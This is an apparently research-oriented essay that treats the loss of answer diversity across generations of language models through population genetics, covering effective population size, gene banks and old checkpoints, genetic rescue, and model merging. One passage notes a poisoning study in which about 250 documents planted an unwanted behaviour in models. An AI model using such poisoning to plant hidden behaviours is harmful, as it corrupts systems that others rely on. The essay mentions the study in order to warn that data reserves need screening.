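Suppose heterozygosity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over five generations of models. The ratio is 0.75 and its fifth root is about 0.944, so the lineage loses about 5.6% of its remaining heterozygosity each generation. Because each sample contains one answer, not two gene copies, the loss per generation equals 1/Ne, and Ne is about 18.

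If each generation trained on 10,000 independent samples, drift would have reduced heterozygosity only to 0.7996 on average, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.01. Sampling alone therefore cannot explain a fall to 0.60.

That conclusion holds only if the samples and the heterozygosity refer to the same prompts. If the 10,000 samples were 20 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the model learned each prompt separately, drift alone would reduce heterozygosity within a prompt to 0.62. But training on one prompt also affects a model's answers to similar prompts, so the relevant sample size lies between 20 and 10,000. Developers could estimate it by training on randomly chosen answers and varying the number per prompt.

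An Ne of 18 therefore measures how much variety the lineage lost without identifying the cause. It means that drift in a sample of 18 would have removed as much variety, not that the lineage ever passed through a set of 18 answers. Selection can produce the same figure. Suppose the lineage has unlimited data and starts with five equally common ideas, one of which becomes 1.43 times as likely relative to each of the others in every generation. After five generations that idea has a 60% share, the others have 10% each, and heterozygosity is 0.60. If each model is the reference for the next and β is 0.1, Slocum and colleagues' formula implies that raters need to prefer this idea only 50.9% of the time.

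Because collecting more samples slows only drift, developers should compare Ne with the actual sample size before deciding what to change.

Researchers also need to compare each model with the right parent. In Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, SFT reduced the average embedding distance between answers in Olmo 3's Think lineage to 38% of the base model's. Drift reduces this distance at the same rate as it reduces heterozygosity, so the formula would give an Ne of 1.6 for a model trained on 2.3 million solutions. But the model may have learned to give answers as narrow as those of its two teachers. To estimate the loss from sampling, researchers would have to compare the variety of the model's answers with that of its teachers' answers to the same prompts.

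### When the estimate misleads

Preference training violates the formula's assumption that no type has an advantage. Livestock breeding does too, so geneticists test for selection separately. Doekes and colleagues did this by gene dropping, which simulates gene variants passing at random through the bulls' real pedigree. They compared the simulated changes in frequency with the real ones over roughly five generations. Of 75,538 genetic markers, 0.65% changed by more than a threshold that only 0.1% should exceed under drift. The markers are not independent, because animals inherit neighbouring ones together, but the excess suggests selection.

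Developers could do something similar for a lineage of models by repeatedly drawing samples of the size actually used from the earlier model's answers, and calculating how much each idea's share changes by chance. If an idea's share changed far more in the real lineage, something other than chance must have influenced it. This would take much less compute than training extra lineages, but it would not show whether raters favoured the idea or the learner made common ideas more common.

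The trend in Ne can also help distinguish drift from selection. With a constant sample size, drift gives roughly the same Ne in every generation. In the earlier example, where users repeatedly choose between two samples and 60% prefer A, selection makes Ne fall from 100 in the first round to about 7 in the tenth, even with unlimited samples. Selection can also increase heterozygosity for a while by making a rare answer more common, and the formula then gives a negative Ne, as it did for the Dutch-Flemish bulls born between 2001 and 2005, whose inbreeding rates were slightly below zero.

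The estimated Ne also depends on how ideas are divided into types, since open-ended text has no fixed list of ideas. Suppose a stricter judge divides each idea in the worked example into four equally common versions. Heterozygosity then falls from 0.95 to 0.90 instead of from 0.80 to 0.60, and the estimated Ne rises from 18 to 93. Under pure drift, broad and narrow categories should give the same Ne on average, because drift affects all individuals alike, however they are grouped. A large difference between the two estimates is therefore evidence that drift was not the main cause of the lost diversity.

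Some kinds of output may have no useful types. Yoon and colleagues point out that in image generation the possible combinations of pixels are nearly continuous, so no output is ever lost. They instead track measurable traits, such as the amount of fine detail in a picture. In their model of selection, a trait's average keeps moving in one direction while its variance settles at a constant level. An Ne based on variance would then not show that the pictures were still changing.

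Learners that smooth their distributions cause a different error, because they produce spurious items that look like diversity. Suppose one answer in ten from the final model in the worked example is a unique piece of nonsense. Measured heterozygosity would be 0.68 instead of 0.60, and the estimate of Ne would rise from 18 to 30. Excluding invalid answers would correct this, though someone would have to decide which unusual answers are invalid.

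### Comparison with existing diversity measures

Ne is calculated from two heterozygosity values and a number of generations, so it contains no extra information about how varied the answers are. The effective number of ideas, calculated from the same heterozygosity values, is easier to interpret. It fell from 5 to 2.5 in the worked example. Ne is more useful for comparing rates of loss between lineages of different lengths, and for checking whether there were enough training samples to rule out drift.

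The estimate of Ne is imprecise when losses are small. If heterozygosity falls from 0.80 to 0.79 over five generations, Ne is about 400. But if the second measurement could be off by 0.01 in either direction, Ne could be anything from about 200 to infinity.

Ne is also a poor guide to the loss of rare types. Allendorf and colleagues show this with herring in the central Baltic Sea, whose numbers fell from about 31 billion to 9 billion between 1974 and 2021. They calculate that a decline of this size would eventually reduce heterozygosity only from 0.997 to 0.989, but the number of variants of a gene from about 5,500 to 1,700. Two populations with the same Ne can also lose variants at very different rates. In their simulations, a population of 99 females and one male kept more variants than a population of two females and two males, though both had an Ne of about 4.

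Rare variants matter mainly in the long run. Allendorf and colleagues give the example of captive birds in which 1% of gene copies are of a variant that greatly improves endurance. The variant makes little difference to the first response to selection, but it determines how much selection can eventually improve endurance. Similarly, a solution method that appears in 1% of a model's answers hardly affects heterozygosity, but later training can reinforce it only if the model still produces it. Allendorf and colleagues recommend that conservation guidelines cover the number of variants as well as heterozygosity. For models, this would mean also counting the different ideas in a fixed number of answers.

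### Kinship between models

Zoos manage small populations by calculating each animal's average kinship with the whole population, called its mean kinship, and breeding animals with low values first. For models, the equivalent of kinship could be the probability that answers from two models express the same idea. The average of this probability over all pairs, including each model paired with itself, equals one minus the heterozygosity of the pooled answers. But a model that wrote nonsense would have the lowest mean kinship, so developers would have to check quality separately.

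Pedigrees are less informative for models than for animals. Gilestro notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, most of them derived from a few foundation models, and that researchers have begun to map their family trees. An animal passes on half its genes, so breeders can calculate expected kinship from a pedigree alone. A fine-tuned model starts with all its parent's weights, and its training determines how far it diverges from them. A family tree based on weights also leaves out teacher models whose answers were used as training data. Even in cattle, the correlation between pedigree kinship and a DNA-based measure fell from 0.97 for bulls born in 1986 to 0.88 for those born in 2015.

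Researchers who merge models have proposed a measure called model kinship, which compares how far and in what direction two models' weights have moved from a shared base model. It can reveal undocumented relationships, but two models with different weights may still give the same answers.

Another measure is the effective number of independent models. If M models make errors of the same average size, and each pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, then averaging their answers reduces the error variance as much as averaging

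M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models would. For 15 models with a correlation of 0.46, the value reported for one group of leading models, the effective number is about 2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.46, or 2.2.

The effective number of models depends on the purpose. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of several correlated models has a rare ability. If each of the 15 models has a 10% chance of having it and the correlation is again 0.46, the chance that at least one does is 47%, compared with 79% if they were independent. Six independent models would also give about 47%, so the group counts as six models for preserving a rare ability, but as two for averaging out errors.

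Embedding similarity cannot replace ρ in these formulas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same question typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. If 25 models each gave a different idea, using 0.7 in the formula would give an effective number of 1.4, although the user would see 25 ideas. An error correlation has to be calculated by comparing the models' errors on questions with known answers.

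Developers could also use kinship to choose training data, as breeders use it to choose parents in optimal contribution selection. Suppose teacher A's answers have an average quality of 0.90 and teacher B's 0.80. Two answers from the same teacher express the same idea half the time, and answers from different teachers do so a tenth of the time. If developers used only A, the chance that two training answers match would be 0.5. If they capped that chance at 0.4, the best mixture would be about 85% from A and 15% from B, and average quality would fall only to 0.885.

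None of the remedies in the earlier trials set such a cap on a whole training set. The result would depend on how developers measured matching ideas, because any similarity the measure missed could still grow, as it could in the cattle programme.

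## Diversity reserves: gene banks, real data and old checkpoints

Capping kinship slows the loss of variety but cannot bring back lost types. For that, breeders need a diversity reserve, which is stored material that predates the current population or comes from outside it. In *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020) used one to restore two lost male lines of Holstein cattle.

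A bull passes his Y chromosome only to his sons, so a male line ends when breeders stop using its bulls. By the 2010s, two lines accounted for 99.84% of North American Holstein bulls used for artificial insemination, and a third for the other 0.16%, according to *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages*. But a government gene bank in Colorado still held semen from two other lines, which had split from the surviving ones before 1890. Dechow and colleagues used the semen to fertilise eggs from elite modern cows, producing seven bulls and eight heifers.

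Dechow, Ziegler and colleagues report in *Genetic update of lost Holstein male lineages* that only 3% of the thawed sperm from Pilot, a stored bull born in 1954, could swim. His sons and those of the other stored bull were 3.4 genetic standard deviations better than their fathers on a measure of lifetime profit, largely because of their mothers' high genetic merit. (A genetic standard deviation measures the typical spread of inherited merit between animals.) The 2020 paper concludes that such lines can reach the breed average in one generation. The earlier report ranks five of the sons only between the 5th and 14th percentiles, so the two papers probably use different comparison groups.

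Producing these bulls has not restored diversity across the breed. Each bull got half his genes from his modern mother, and his daughters do not inherit his Y chromosome. Dechow told Hoard's Dairyman (2020) that spreading the recovered diversity through the breed was "a long-term prospect with no guarantee of success".

### What gene banks hold and what they cost

The American gene bank has more than a million samples from over 55,000 animals (Oldenbroek and Windig, 2022, *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks*). Breeders and researchers have used samples from more than 6,000 of those animals to add diversity, rebuild populations or do research.

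Gene banks most often store semen, but it carries only the father's half of the genes. To rebuild an extinct breed from semen, breeders inseminate cows of another breed, then their daughters, and so on down the generations. After five such crosses, about 97% of the genes come from the lost breed. Frozen embryos avoid the repeated crossing, but they cost more, and breeders must choose the parents before storage.

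Gene banks usually aim to store enough material to rebuild a breed with an effective population size of 50. *Incorporation of Biotechnologies into Gene Banking Strategies* (Blackburn, Azevedo and Purdy, 2023) reports that only 9.5% of the world's local breeds have any material in storage, and only 3.6% of breeds have enough to be rebuilt.

Storing semen in a gene bank is cheap. In *Optimizing ex situ genetic resource collections for European livestock conservation*, De Oliveira Silva, Vosough Ahmadi and colleagues (2018) collected figures from 11 European gene banks that together held about 1.6 million doses. Storing a dose cost between €0.05 and €3.88. Collecting semen from a bull on a farm cost between €30 and €500. The banks' fixed costs, mainly labour, rent and equipment, ranged from €36,000 to €338,000 a year and added up to about €1.3 million.

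Model developers can maintain a reserve more easily than gene banks, which have to ration semen because each use depletes the stock. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and copying a saved checkpoint does not use it up.

### Why stored material falls behind

Frozen semen preserves a bull's genes while selection changes the rest of the breed. Leroy, Danchin-Burge and Verrier (2011) simulated this for a dairy breed in *Impact of the use of cryobank samples in a selected cattle breed*. Eight generations of selection raised a production trait, such as milk yield, by 6.7 genetic standard deviations and lowered a trait that tends to fall as production rises, such as fertility, by 2. Compared with later generations, a bull stored at the start would therefore be far behind on milk yield but ahead on fertility.

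The genetic gap between stored material and the current population can be small enough to close. *Reintroducing genetic diversity in populations from cryopreserved material* (Jacques, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) describes Naif, a bull of the French Abondance breed born in 1977. Breeders used his stored semen again between 2004 and 2009 because his family had almost vanished from the breeding programme. By then he was about one genetic standard deviation behind other bulls on total merit, but 0.7 standard deviations ahead on reproduction.

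Breeders mated the bull with better cows than they gave other bulls. Two generations later, his descendants were only 0.07 standard deviations behind on total merit and still 0.2 ahead on reproduction. Descendants from his second period of use that were born in 2017 were also slightly less inbred, at 8.0% compared with 8.7%. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single bull in a breed that improves slowly, and they are due in large part to his good mates.

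Old language models have a similar handicap. The Olmo 3 base model gives much more varied answers than the reasoning model trained from it, but solves far fewer school mathematics problems on the first try. Developers who want its variety have to find a way to get it without also getting its lack of skill.

### Fresh real data as immigration

Small populations also gain variety from immigrants. For models, the immigrants can be samples of human-written data. Gilestro extends the Wright–Fisher model so that each generation trains on n samples of the previous model's output plus m fresh samples of real data. Heterozygosity then settles at the level where new arrivals make up for what drift removes:

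H_eq = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the heterozygosity of the real data.

The formula comes from drawing two samples from the training set with replacement, which has (n + m)² equally likely outcomes. In n(n − 1) of them, the draws are two different pieces of model output, which differ in type with probability H, the previous model's heterozygosity. In m(2n + m − 1) of them, the draws are different samples and at least one is real. Once the lineage has settled, these differ in type with average probability H*. In the remaining n + m outcomes, both draws are the same sample, so they match. Setting the new heterozygosity equal to the old one gives the formula.

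When m is much smaller than n, the formula simplifies to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. The table compares two values of n. Its last column gives the chance that the m real samples include a particular item that appears once in 10,000 samples.

| Real samples per generation | Diversity kept, n = 200 | Diversity kept, n = 2 million | Chance of including the rare item |
|---|---|---|---|
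| 1 | 66.6% | 66.7% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

One real sample per generation therefore keeps two-thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95%, however much model output there is. Conservationists use a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation. It works for populations of any size because a larger population loses less diversity to drift and so needs a smaller share of newcomers.

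But these are long-run levels, and the time needed to reach them depends heavily on n. With ten real samples and an n of 200, the gap between current and final diversity shrinks by about 10% per generation. With an n of 2 million, it shrinks by about 0.001% per generation, so the lineage would need tens of thousands of generations to approach its final level. Ten real samples would make no practical difference to such a lineage, and it would hardly need them, because drift alone would remove only 0.005% of its heterozygosity in 100 generations.

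The count rule also applies only to keeping variety, not to restoring it quickly. Suppose a lineage has collapsed to one answer, and its next training set has 2 million copies of that answer and ten real samples. A model that learns these proportions will give other answers at most once in 200,000 tries. The lineage can recover quickly only if real data makes up a substantial share of the training set.

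### How much real data a rare item needs

Heterozygosity depends mostly on common types, so ten samples can preserve nearly all of it while missing almost everything rare. The chance that m real samples include an item of frequency p is about 1 − e^(−mp), so taking 1/p samples gives a 63% chance of including it. For an item that appears once in 10,000 samples, a 63% chance requires 10,000 real samples in every generation, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Gilestro treats 1/p as a lower bound, because an item that enters the training set once can easily be lost when the next model's data are drawn.

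A fixed amount of data preserves more of a topic's rare items if it all comes from that topic. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, using all the data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%. A developer who wants to preserve unusual proof methods should therefore collect proofs rather than general human text, which contains very few.

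Some evidence supports counting samples instead of measuring their share. Gilestro cites an earlier finding that the number of real samples predicts collapse better than their proportion does. Gilestro also cites a result in which about 250 documents taught a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on twenty times as much data. The researchers were planting an unwanted behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 250 examples would preserve a useful one. It does mean that a few hundred bad documents in a reserve could do harm, so developers need to check it carefully.

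Trained networks seem to need more real data than the formula suggests. Gilestro's image generator, which went from 30 kinds of handwritten digit to one in 15 generations, kept all 30 when about 10% of each generation's training data was real. In the simulation with an n of 200, a training set with about 5% real data kept 95% of the heterozygosity. Gilestro attributes the difference to the network tending to make common digits more common. But the two figures measure different things, because a network can keep every kind of digit and still draw some of them far too rarely. A small network that generated sequences improved gradually as the share of real data rose, and there was no point at which adding a little more stopped helping.

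### Reusing a fixed store

The formula assumes new real samples every time, but a reserve is usually a fixed collection that developers use repeatedly. Seddik and colleagues analysed this case. Each model in their theory trains on the same N real samples, plus n samples from the model before it. When n is much larger than N, their formula implies that heterozygosity settles at

H* × (1 − 1/N) × 2N/(2N + 1)

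The extra factor, 1 − 1/N, accounts for the variety lost when someone first chose what to store. Ten stored samples keep about 86% of the source's heterozygosity, compared with 95% for ten fresh ones. A hundred stored samples keep 98.5%. A single stored sample keeps none, because it represents only one type.

The difference matters more for rare items. If developers store 10,000 samples, an item with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out, and the store can then never restore it. Fresh samples drawn in each generation could still include it. But an item that did get into the store is in every later training set, so drift cannot remove it from the lineage's data.

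A lineage can also stay about as varied while the probabilities of particular types shift. In simulations with 100 real samples, Seddik and colleagues found that adding more model output hardly affected heterozygosity but moved the distribution further from that of the first model. Their theory guarantees that the distribution stays close to the first model's when there is far less model output than real data, but this condition may be much stricter than necessary.

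They also trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on Shakespeare. When they trained each later model only on the previous model's text, the predictions moved steadily away from those of the first model. Mixing in the original text kept the predictions stable. This shows that a fixed store can prevent degradation, but they measured only this distance and prediction error, not how many kinds of writing survived.

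Developers have to set the store aside early. In Gilestro's simulation, a population whose "real" data came from its own collapsed output never recovered the lost items, however many samples it received. New text from the web may already include model output, so old collections with known origins are a safer reserve.

### Pretraining text and replay

InstructGPT's developers used a reserve of this kind in 2022. During RLHF, they also trained the model to predict some of its original pretraining text, which reduced the drop in scores that RLHF had caused on tests such as reading comprehension and translation. This was meant to restore accuracy, and the better scores do not show that the model's answers became more varied. Some later developers have constrained the model less tightly to its starting point. Olmo 3's final training stage, for example, has no KL penalty.

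Pretraining text may also do little for the variety of an assistant's answers. Training on novels and news articles preserves the model's ability to continue such texts, but preference training can still make it favour one joke when a user asks for a joke. Human answers to the same kinds of request would be a more direct reserve. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments support this, since fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers brought the variety of their models' answers close to that of people's.

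Replay, which mixes old training examples into new training, is common in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new skills without forgetting old ones. Gilestro notes that researchers in the field have reported replay rates from 1% to 25% and argues that these rates agree better when expressed as the number of replayed examples per training step.

In Gilestro's own experiment, three lineages of a 1.5-billion-weight model each learned six skills, one per generation. Each generation trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 examples of earlier ones. In lineages that never merged with another model, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly over the six generations, from 85% to 88%. Every version of the experiment included examples of earlier skills, so it is unclear how much they helped preserve the first skill. The experiment also measured accuracy on tasks such as reading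 comprehension, where a model can score perfectly with no variety in its answers.

### Going back towards an old checkpoint

A saved model can also serve as a reserve. The simplest way to use one is to average its weights with those of the current model. WARP, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, includes a step that uses this averaging after reinforcement learning to move the weights part of the way back towards the starting model. The researchers judged WARP mainly by the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the starting model.

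The theory of the KL penalty suggests that averaging a trained model's weights with those of its reference model should restore some variety. At the optimum, an answer's log-probability is its reference log-probability plus its reward divided by β, up to a constant. Averaging this equally with the reference log-probability halves the reward term, which is the same as doubling β. When 60% of raters prefer answer A to an answer B that was equally common before training, a β of 0.1 gives A about 98% of the output, and averaging the log-probabilities lowers this to about 88%. Averaging weights only approximates averaging log-probabilities, and the approximation is best when training has changed the weights little.

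This kind of reserve thus weakens the effects of past selection, including gains in accuracy and safety, because averaging partly reverses useful changes along with harmful losses of variety.

Restoring only part of the old model may be a better compromise. Zhang, Wang and Soh made hybrid models by restoring a few layers from the base model, and these gave more varied answers with little loss of quality. This is more direct evidence on diversity than Gilestro's result, which was that merging with an ancestor gave better accuracy than merging with a contemporary.

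### When the same selection continues

If developers restore a lost answer and train again with the same reward, the answer will become rare again if raters had scored it lower than the others. If it had disappeared by chance and scores as well as the others, the reward will not select against it.

Leroy and colleagues tested this in their simulated cattle breed. After eight generations, they used the four stored bulls least related to the current population to father 40% of one generation's young bulls. The breeding programme then continued to select for production alone and chose none of the stored bulls' sons as sires. Three generations later, none of the breed's genes came from the stored bulls.

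The outcome changed when the programme had to keep every male line by breeding from the best son of each sire instead of the best sons overall. Three generations later, 6.8% of the breed's genes came from the stored bulls, and average kinship was 2 percentage points lower. Keeping every male line without using stored bulls lowered kinship by about 1 point, so roughly half the reduction came from the rule itself. The loss in the production trait was only 0.08 genetic standard deviations.

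Leroy and colleagues also tested a change in the breeding goal. They chose stored bulls for their combined merit in production and fertility. After three generations, the bulls' genetic contribution was 2.8% when the programme still selected only for production, and 6.5% when it gave the two traits equal weight.

Naif's descendants did well in Abondance cattle for reasons that fit the simulation. He was about one standard deviation behind, whereas most of the simulated bulls chosen for diversity came from the founding generation and were much further behind. Breeders also wanted his line and his reproductive qualities, so they did not judge his sons on milk alone. A lack of demand may be the problem for the restored Holstein lines. In *Holstein's $40,500 Inbreeding Bill*, the trade site The Bullvine found no formal programme for using them, although its search is weak evidence.

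A steady supply of reserve data can stop selection from eliminating an answer, but the count rule no longer applies. Suppose each round of selection multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by 1.5. Without a reserve, B falls from 50% to under 2% in ten rounds and keeps falling. If a tenth of every training set comes from a reserve with equal numbers of A and B, B settles at about 13%. If ten samples in 2 million come from the reserve, B settles at about one in 130,000. The same ten samples would eventually preserve 95% of the diversity against drift alone, because drift weakens as the sample grows.

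Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, in which real pictures in every round kept the classes roughly balanced, supports the use of a steady share.

### What a reserve needs beside it

Developers first need to investigate why an answer disappeared, which they can do by comparing lineages trained with and without the reward. If chance removed it, adding real data occasionally may be enough. If the reward removed it, they need to change the reward or keep a fixed share of reserve data in every round. MARA, for instance, could protect a restored answer that scores above its quality threshold.

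The simulated rule about male lines suggests another safeguard. Developers could group good answers to each prompt by idea and keep the best answer from each group for the next training set, even if several answers from one group score higher than every answer in the other groups. This would still select for quality within each idea, but it would require a judge that can recognise ideas reliably, which is difficult even in mathematics.

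Restored answers may also need improving before anyone compares them with current ones. Breeders mated old bulls with elite cows, and developers could similarly take an unusual idea from a base model and have the current assistant write it well. Raters could then judge the idea without penalising it for the base model's clumsy writing. A trial would have to check that the assistant had not replaced the idea with its usual one.

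Jacques and colleagues warn that stored semen may reintroduce harmful gene variants that breeders have since eliminated, though they found no sign of this among Naif's descendants. Restoring a base model's lost answers carries a similar risk, because they include insults, false claims and dangerous instructions as well as neglected ideas. Developers would have to screen them by current standards.

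Those standards may change, which is a reason to store more than looks useful today. Dairy breeders once selected mainly for milk and later wanted fertility, and some older bulls were better for that. If developers decide that their raters undervalued some kinds of answer, a base checkpoint would help them recover the missing variety. They would also need the original prompts, the losing answers and the individual ratings to find out what the raters had rejected.

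## Managed outcrossing: crossing breeds and combining models

A diversity reserve brings back variety from a population's past. Breeders and conservationists can also add variety from a living population by crossing animals from separate lines. Developers can combine models by averaging their weights, training one on another's answers, or having several models work on the same question.

### The Florida panther

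By the mid-1990s only 20 to 30 Florida panthers remained, more than 1,000 km from the nearest other pumas. In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas among them. *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue* (Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) tracks the results using 40 years of data on 1,192 panthers.

| Measure | Before the release | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
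| Effective population size (Ne) | 2.7 | 62.1 |
| Heterozygosity | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Panthers with kinked tails | 85% | 22% |
| Males with undescended testicles | 55% | 7% |

The population grew more than fivefold, and the benefits were still visible after five generations. There was no comparable population without Texas pumas, so other changes may have contributed to the growth. But panthers with mixed ancestry had fewer defects than those with almost purely Florida ancestry, which suggests that crossing was the main cause of the better health.

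Managers had aimed for the panthers to have about 20% Texas ancestry, but it reached 44% to 52%. They still remained genetically distinct from Texas pumas, and Onorato and colleagues found no sign that the crossing had done harm.

A later study of the panthers' genomes, *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity*, attributes the improvement to higher heterozygosity rather than to fewer harmful gene variants. An animal with one faulty and one healthy copy of a gene is often healthy, so crossing can hide defects without removing them. A language model has only one set of weights, so it cannot benefit in this way and can gain from a cross only by acquiring answers or skills it lacks.

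### Why some rescues fade

Crossing usually helps inbred populations, at least at first. A review of crossing for brook trout, *Is now the time?*, summarises a 2015 meta-analysis by the geneticist Richard Frankham. Crossing was beneficial in nearly 93% of the 156 studies he analysed, and in wild or stressful environments the median gain in fitness (survival and reproduction) was 148%.

These figures overstate what managers can expect from an arbitrary cross. *When gene flow really matters* points out that Frankham concentrated on crosses with a low risk of harm. Onorato and colleagues add that over 80% of the data sets came from plants or short-lived invertebrates, and that only 30 of the studies looked beyond the second generation.

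The wolves of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, show how a rescue can fail later. About 10 to 50 wolves lived there in near-complete isolation for some 70 years, but one wolf arrived from the mainland in 1997 and had 34 offspring. The population's health seemed to improve at first, but the newcomer's descendants then bred with each other. According to *Strongly deleterious mutations are a primary determinant of extinction risk*, the newcomer probably carried harmful recessive variants, which cause damage only when an animal inherits two copies. Inbreeding made it common for wolves to inherit both copies, and only two wolves were left by 2018. *Conservation of biodiversity in the genomics era* reports that the authorities approved a plan to bring in 20 to 30 wolves over three years.

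Part of the problem was that one animal became an ancestor of nearly the whole population, as a popular bull does in a dairy breed. Models that all learned from one outside teacher could likewise become more alike, even if that teacher was unusual at first.

Arctic foxes in Scandinavia had a milder relapse. *Low Persistence of Genetic Rescue Across Generations in the Arctic Fox* reports that inbreeding fell after new foxes arrived but was back at its earlier level in 2016 and 2017, partly because close relatives within the immigrant families had begun to mate. *Sexual selection matters in genetic rescue, but productivity benefits fade over time* also found that productivity gains faded in a multi-generation experiment. The current advice in *Seven reasons why threatened species managers must consider genetic health* is therefore to move small numbers of animals regularly, choosing diverse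 animals with low kinship to the group they join.

### When the parents are too different

A cross can also produce offspring that are less healthy or fertile than their parents, which biologists call outbreeding depression. This can happen because the parents' populations have adapted to different environments, leaving the offspring poorly suited to either, or because crossing separates genes that work well together. This second kind of damage may take a generation to appear, since first-generation offspring still have a complete set of chromosomes from each parent, and only their own offspring inherit mixtures of the two.

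Edmands (2007), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, concluded that the risks of outbreeding, particularly in the second generation, were comparable to those of inbreeding, although there was far more evidence on inbreeding. Others think this concern is excessive for populations that people recently separated. The risk is low if two populations have the same chromosome structure, live in similar environments and have been apart for less than 500 years.

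An experiment on flour beetles supports matching the environments. In *Does genetic rescue disrupt local adaptation?*, researchers added beetles to inbred populations that had adapted to a particular temperature. The newcomers helped in the second and third generations whether or not they shared that adaptation, but by the third generation those that shared it had helped more. Productivity also rose in populations that received no newcomers, probably because the researchers had moved all the beetles to less crowded conditions. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the benefit of crossing.

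### Importing one gene into the Dalmatian

Sometimes breeders need only one gene from outside the breed. *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog* (Bannasch, Safra and colleagues, 2008) traced the Dalmatian's high uric acid levels, which can cause dangerous urinary stones, to a single faulty gene. Every Dalmatian had two faulty copies, so breeders could not remove the fault by selecting among Dalmatians. The fault lies close to a gene that affects spot size, so breeders probably spread it by accident when they selected for a particular pattern, according to *The challenges of pedigree dog health*.

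A breeder crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer, which had the healthy gene, and then repeatedly mated the descendants back to Dalmatians. Each such backcross halves the Pointer ancestry on average, from 50% in the first cross to about 1.6% after five. Half of each litter inherits the healthy gene, so breeders can keep it by breeding only from puppies that test positive for it. The resulting dogs produce little uric acid, and the American Kennel Club has registered them as Dalmatians.

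A backcross repairs one known defect but adds almost no variety elsewhere in the genome. Developers could use the same approach to give a model one missing solution method while keeping the rest of its behaviour nearly unchanged. They would have to know which method was missing and test for it after every round.

### Three ways to combine trained models

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.3 in one of three models and left it unchanged in the other two, the merged model's weight is 0.1 higher than the base model's. Averaging usually requires models with a common starting point, because separately trained networks can store the same skill in different places.

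Changes can also cancel out if one model raises a weight and another lowers it. Methods such as TIES choose a direction for each weight and leave out changes in the opposite direction before averaging. How models were trained also affects how well they merge. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), merging with TIES reduced instruction-following scores by 18% to 36% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning, and by at most 5% for models trained by reinforcement learning.

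Routing avoids merging altogether. Developers keep the specialist models separate and send each question to the one trained for it.

Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued, against Darwin, that blending would halve a rare, useful trait at every cross until it disappeared. Genes are not diluted in this way because an animal inherits each copy whole or not at all.

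The same dilution occurs when a new model learns from the pooled answers of several parents. Suppose one of four parents gives an answer 0.1% of the time, the others never do, and the new model trains on 100 samples. If all the samples come from one randomly chosen parent, the answer has a 2.4% chance of appearing. If they come from all four, the chance is 2.5%. Pooling makes the parent that gives the answer four times as likely to contribute samples, but the answer is then only a quarter as common among them. Gilestro proves that these effects cancel for very rare answers. For more common answers they do not, and if that parent gives the answer 5% of the time, pooling raises the chance from 25% to 72%.

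Averaging models' weights may be worse for variety than pooling their answers, because it roughly averages their log-probabilities, which penalises any answer that has a very low probability under one parent model. The table shows this effect for two models that each have a different most likely idea and share a less likely one, idea C.

| | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 0.01% | 10% |
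| Second model | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
| Pooled answers | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Averaged log-probabilities | 8% | 8% | 84% |

In this example, the merged model mostly gives the one idea that its parents shared. Real merges may behave differently, but an accuracy test would not reveal this problem if all three ideas were acceptable.

### Merging specialists

Gilestro trained specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic from the same base model, each with a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged base model. On easy tasks, merging the three produced a more accurate model than the best specialist, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.59 for a base model with 0.5 billion weights, and 0.87 compared with 0.81 for one with 7 billion. This benefit is similar to the Fisher–Muller effect in genetics, in which sexual reproduction brings together useful variants that arose in different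 individuals. With the smaller model, conflict-aware merging was not detectably better than plain averaging.

On hard tasks with the larger model, averaging only matched the best specialist, at 0.41, while routing reached 0.50 and scored highest in all three training runs. The gap was wider with a different base model, at 0.33 for routing against 0.17 for averaging. Gilestro's explanation is that averaging dilutes each specialist's changes to a half or a third of their strength. This does little harm when the base model can already do most of the task, but hard tasks need those changes at full strength.

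Routing had the advantage that every question clearly belonged to one specialist, whereas no single model is the obvious choice for a request for a metaphor. Developers could choose a model at random for each request, which would give users the variety of the whole group, but each model would remain as narrow as before.

### Six generations of merging

To see what happens when merging is repeated, Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-weight model for six generations. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. All three learned the same six skills, but in different orders. After learning each skill, a lineage could merge with a partner.

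| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge with another were about as accurate as those that never merged, but their accuracy then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could refuse a merge had an early accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for those that never merged. They refused 44% of merges at first and all of them by the end, when their accuracy matched that of the lineages that never merged.

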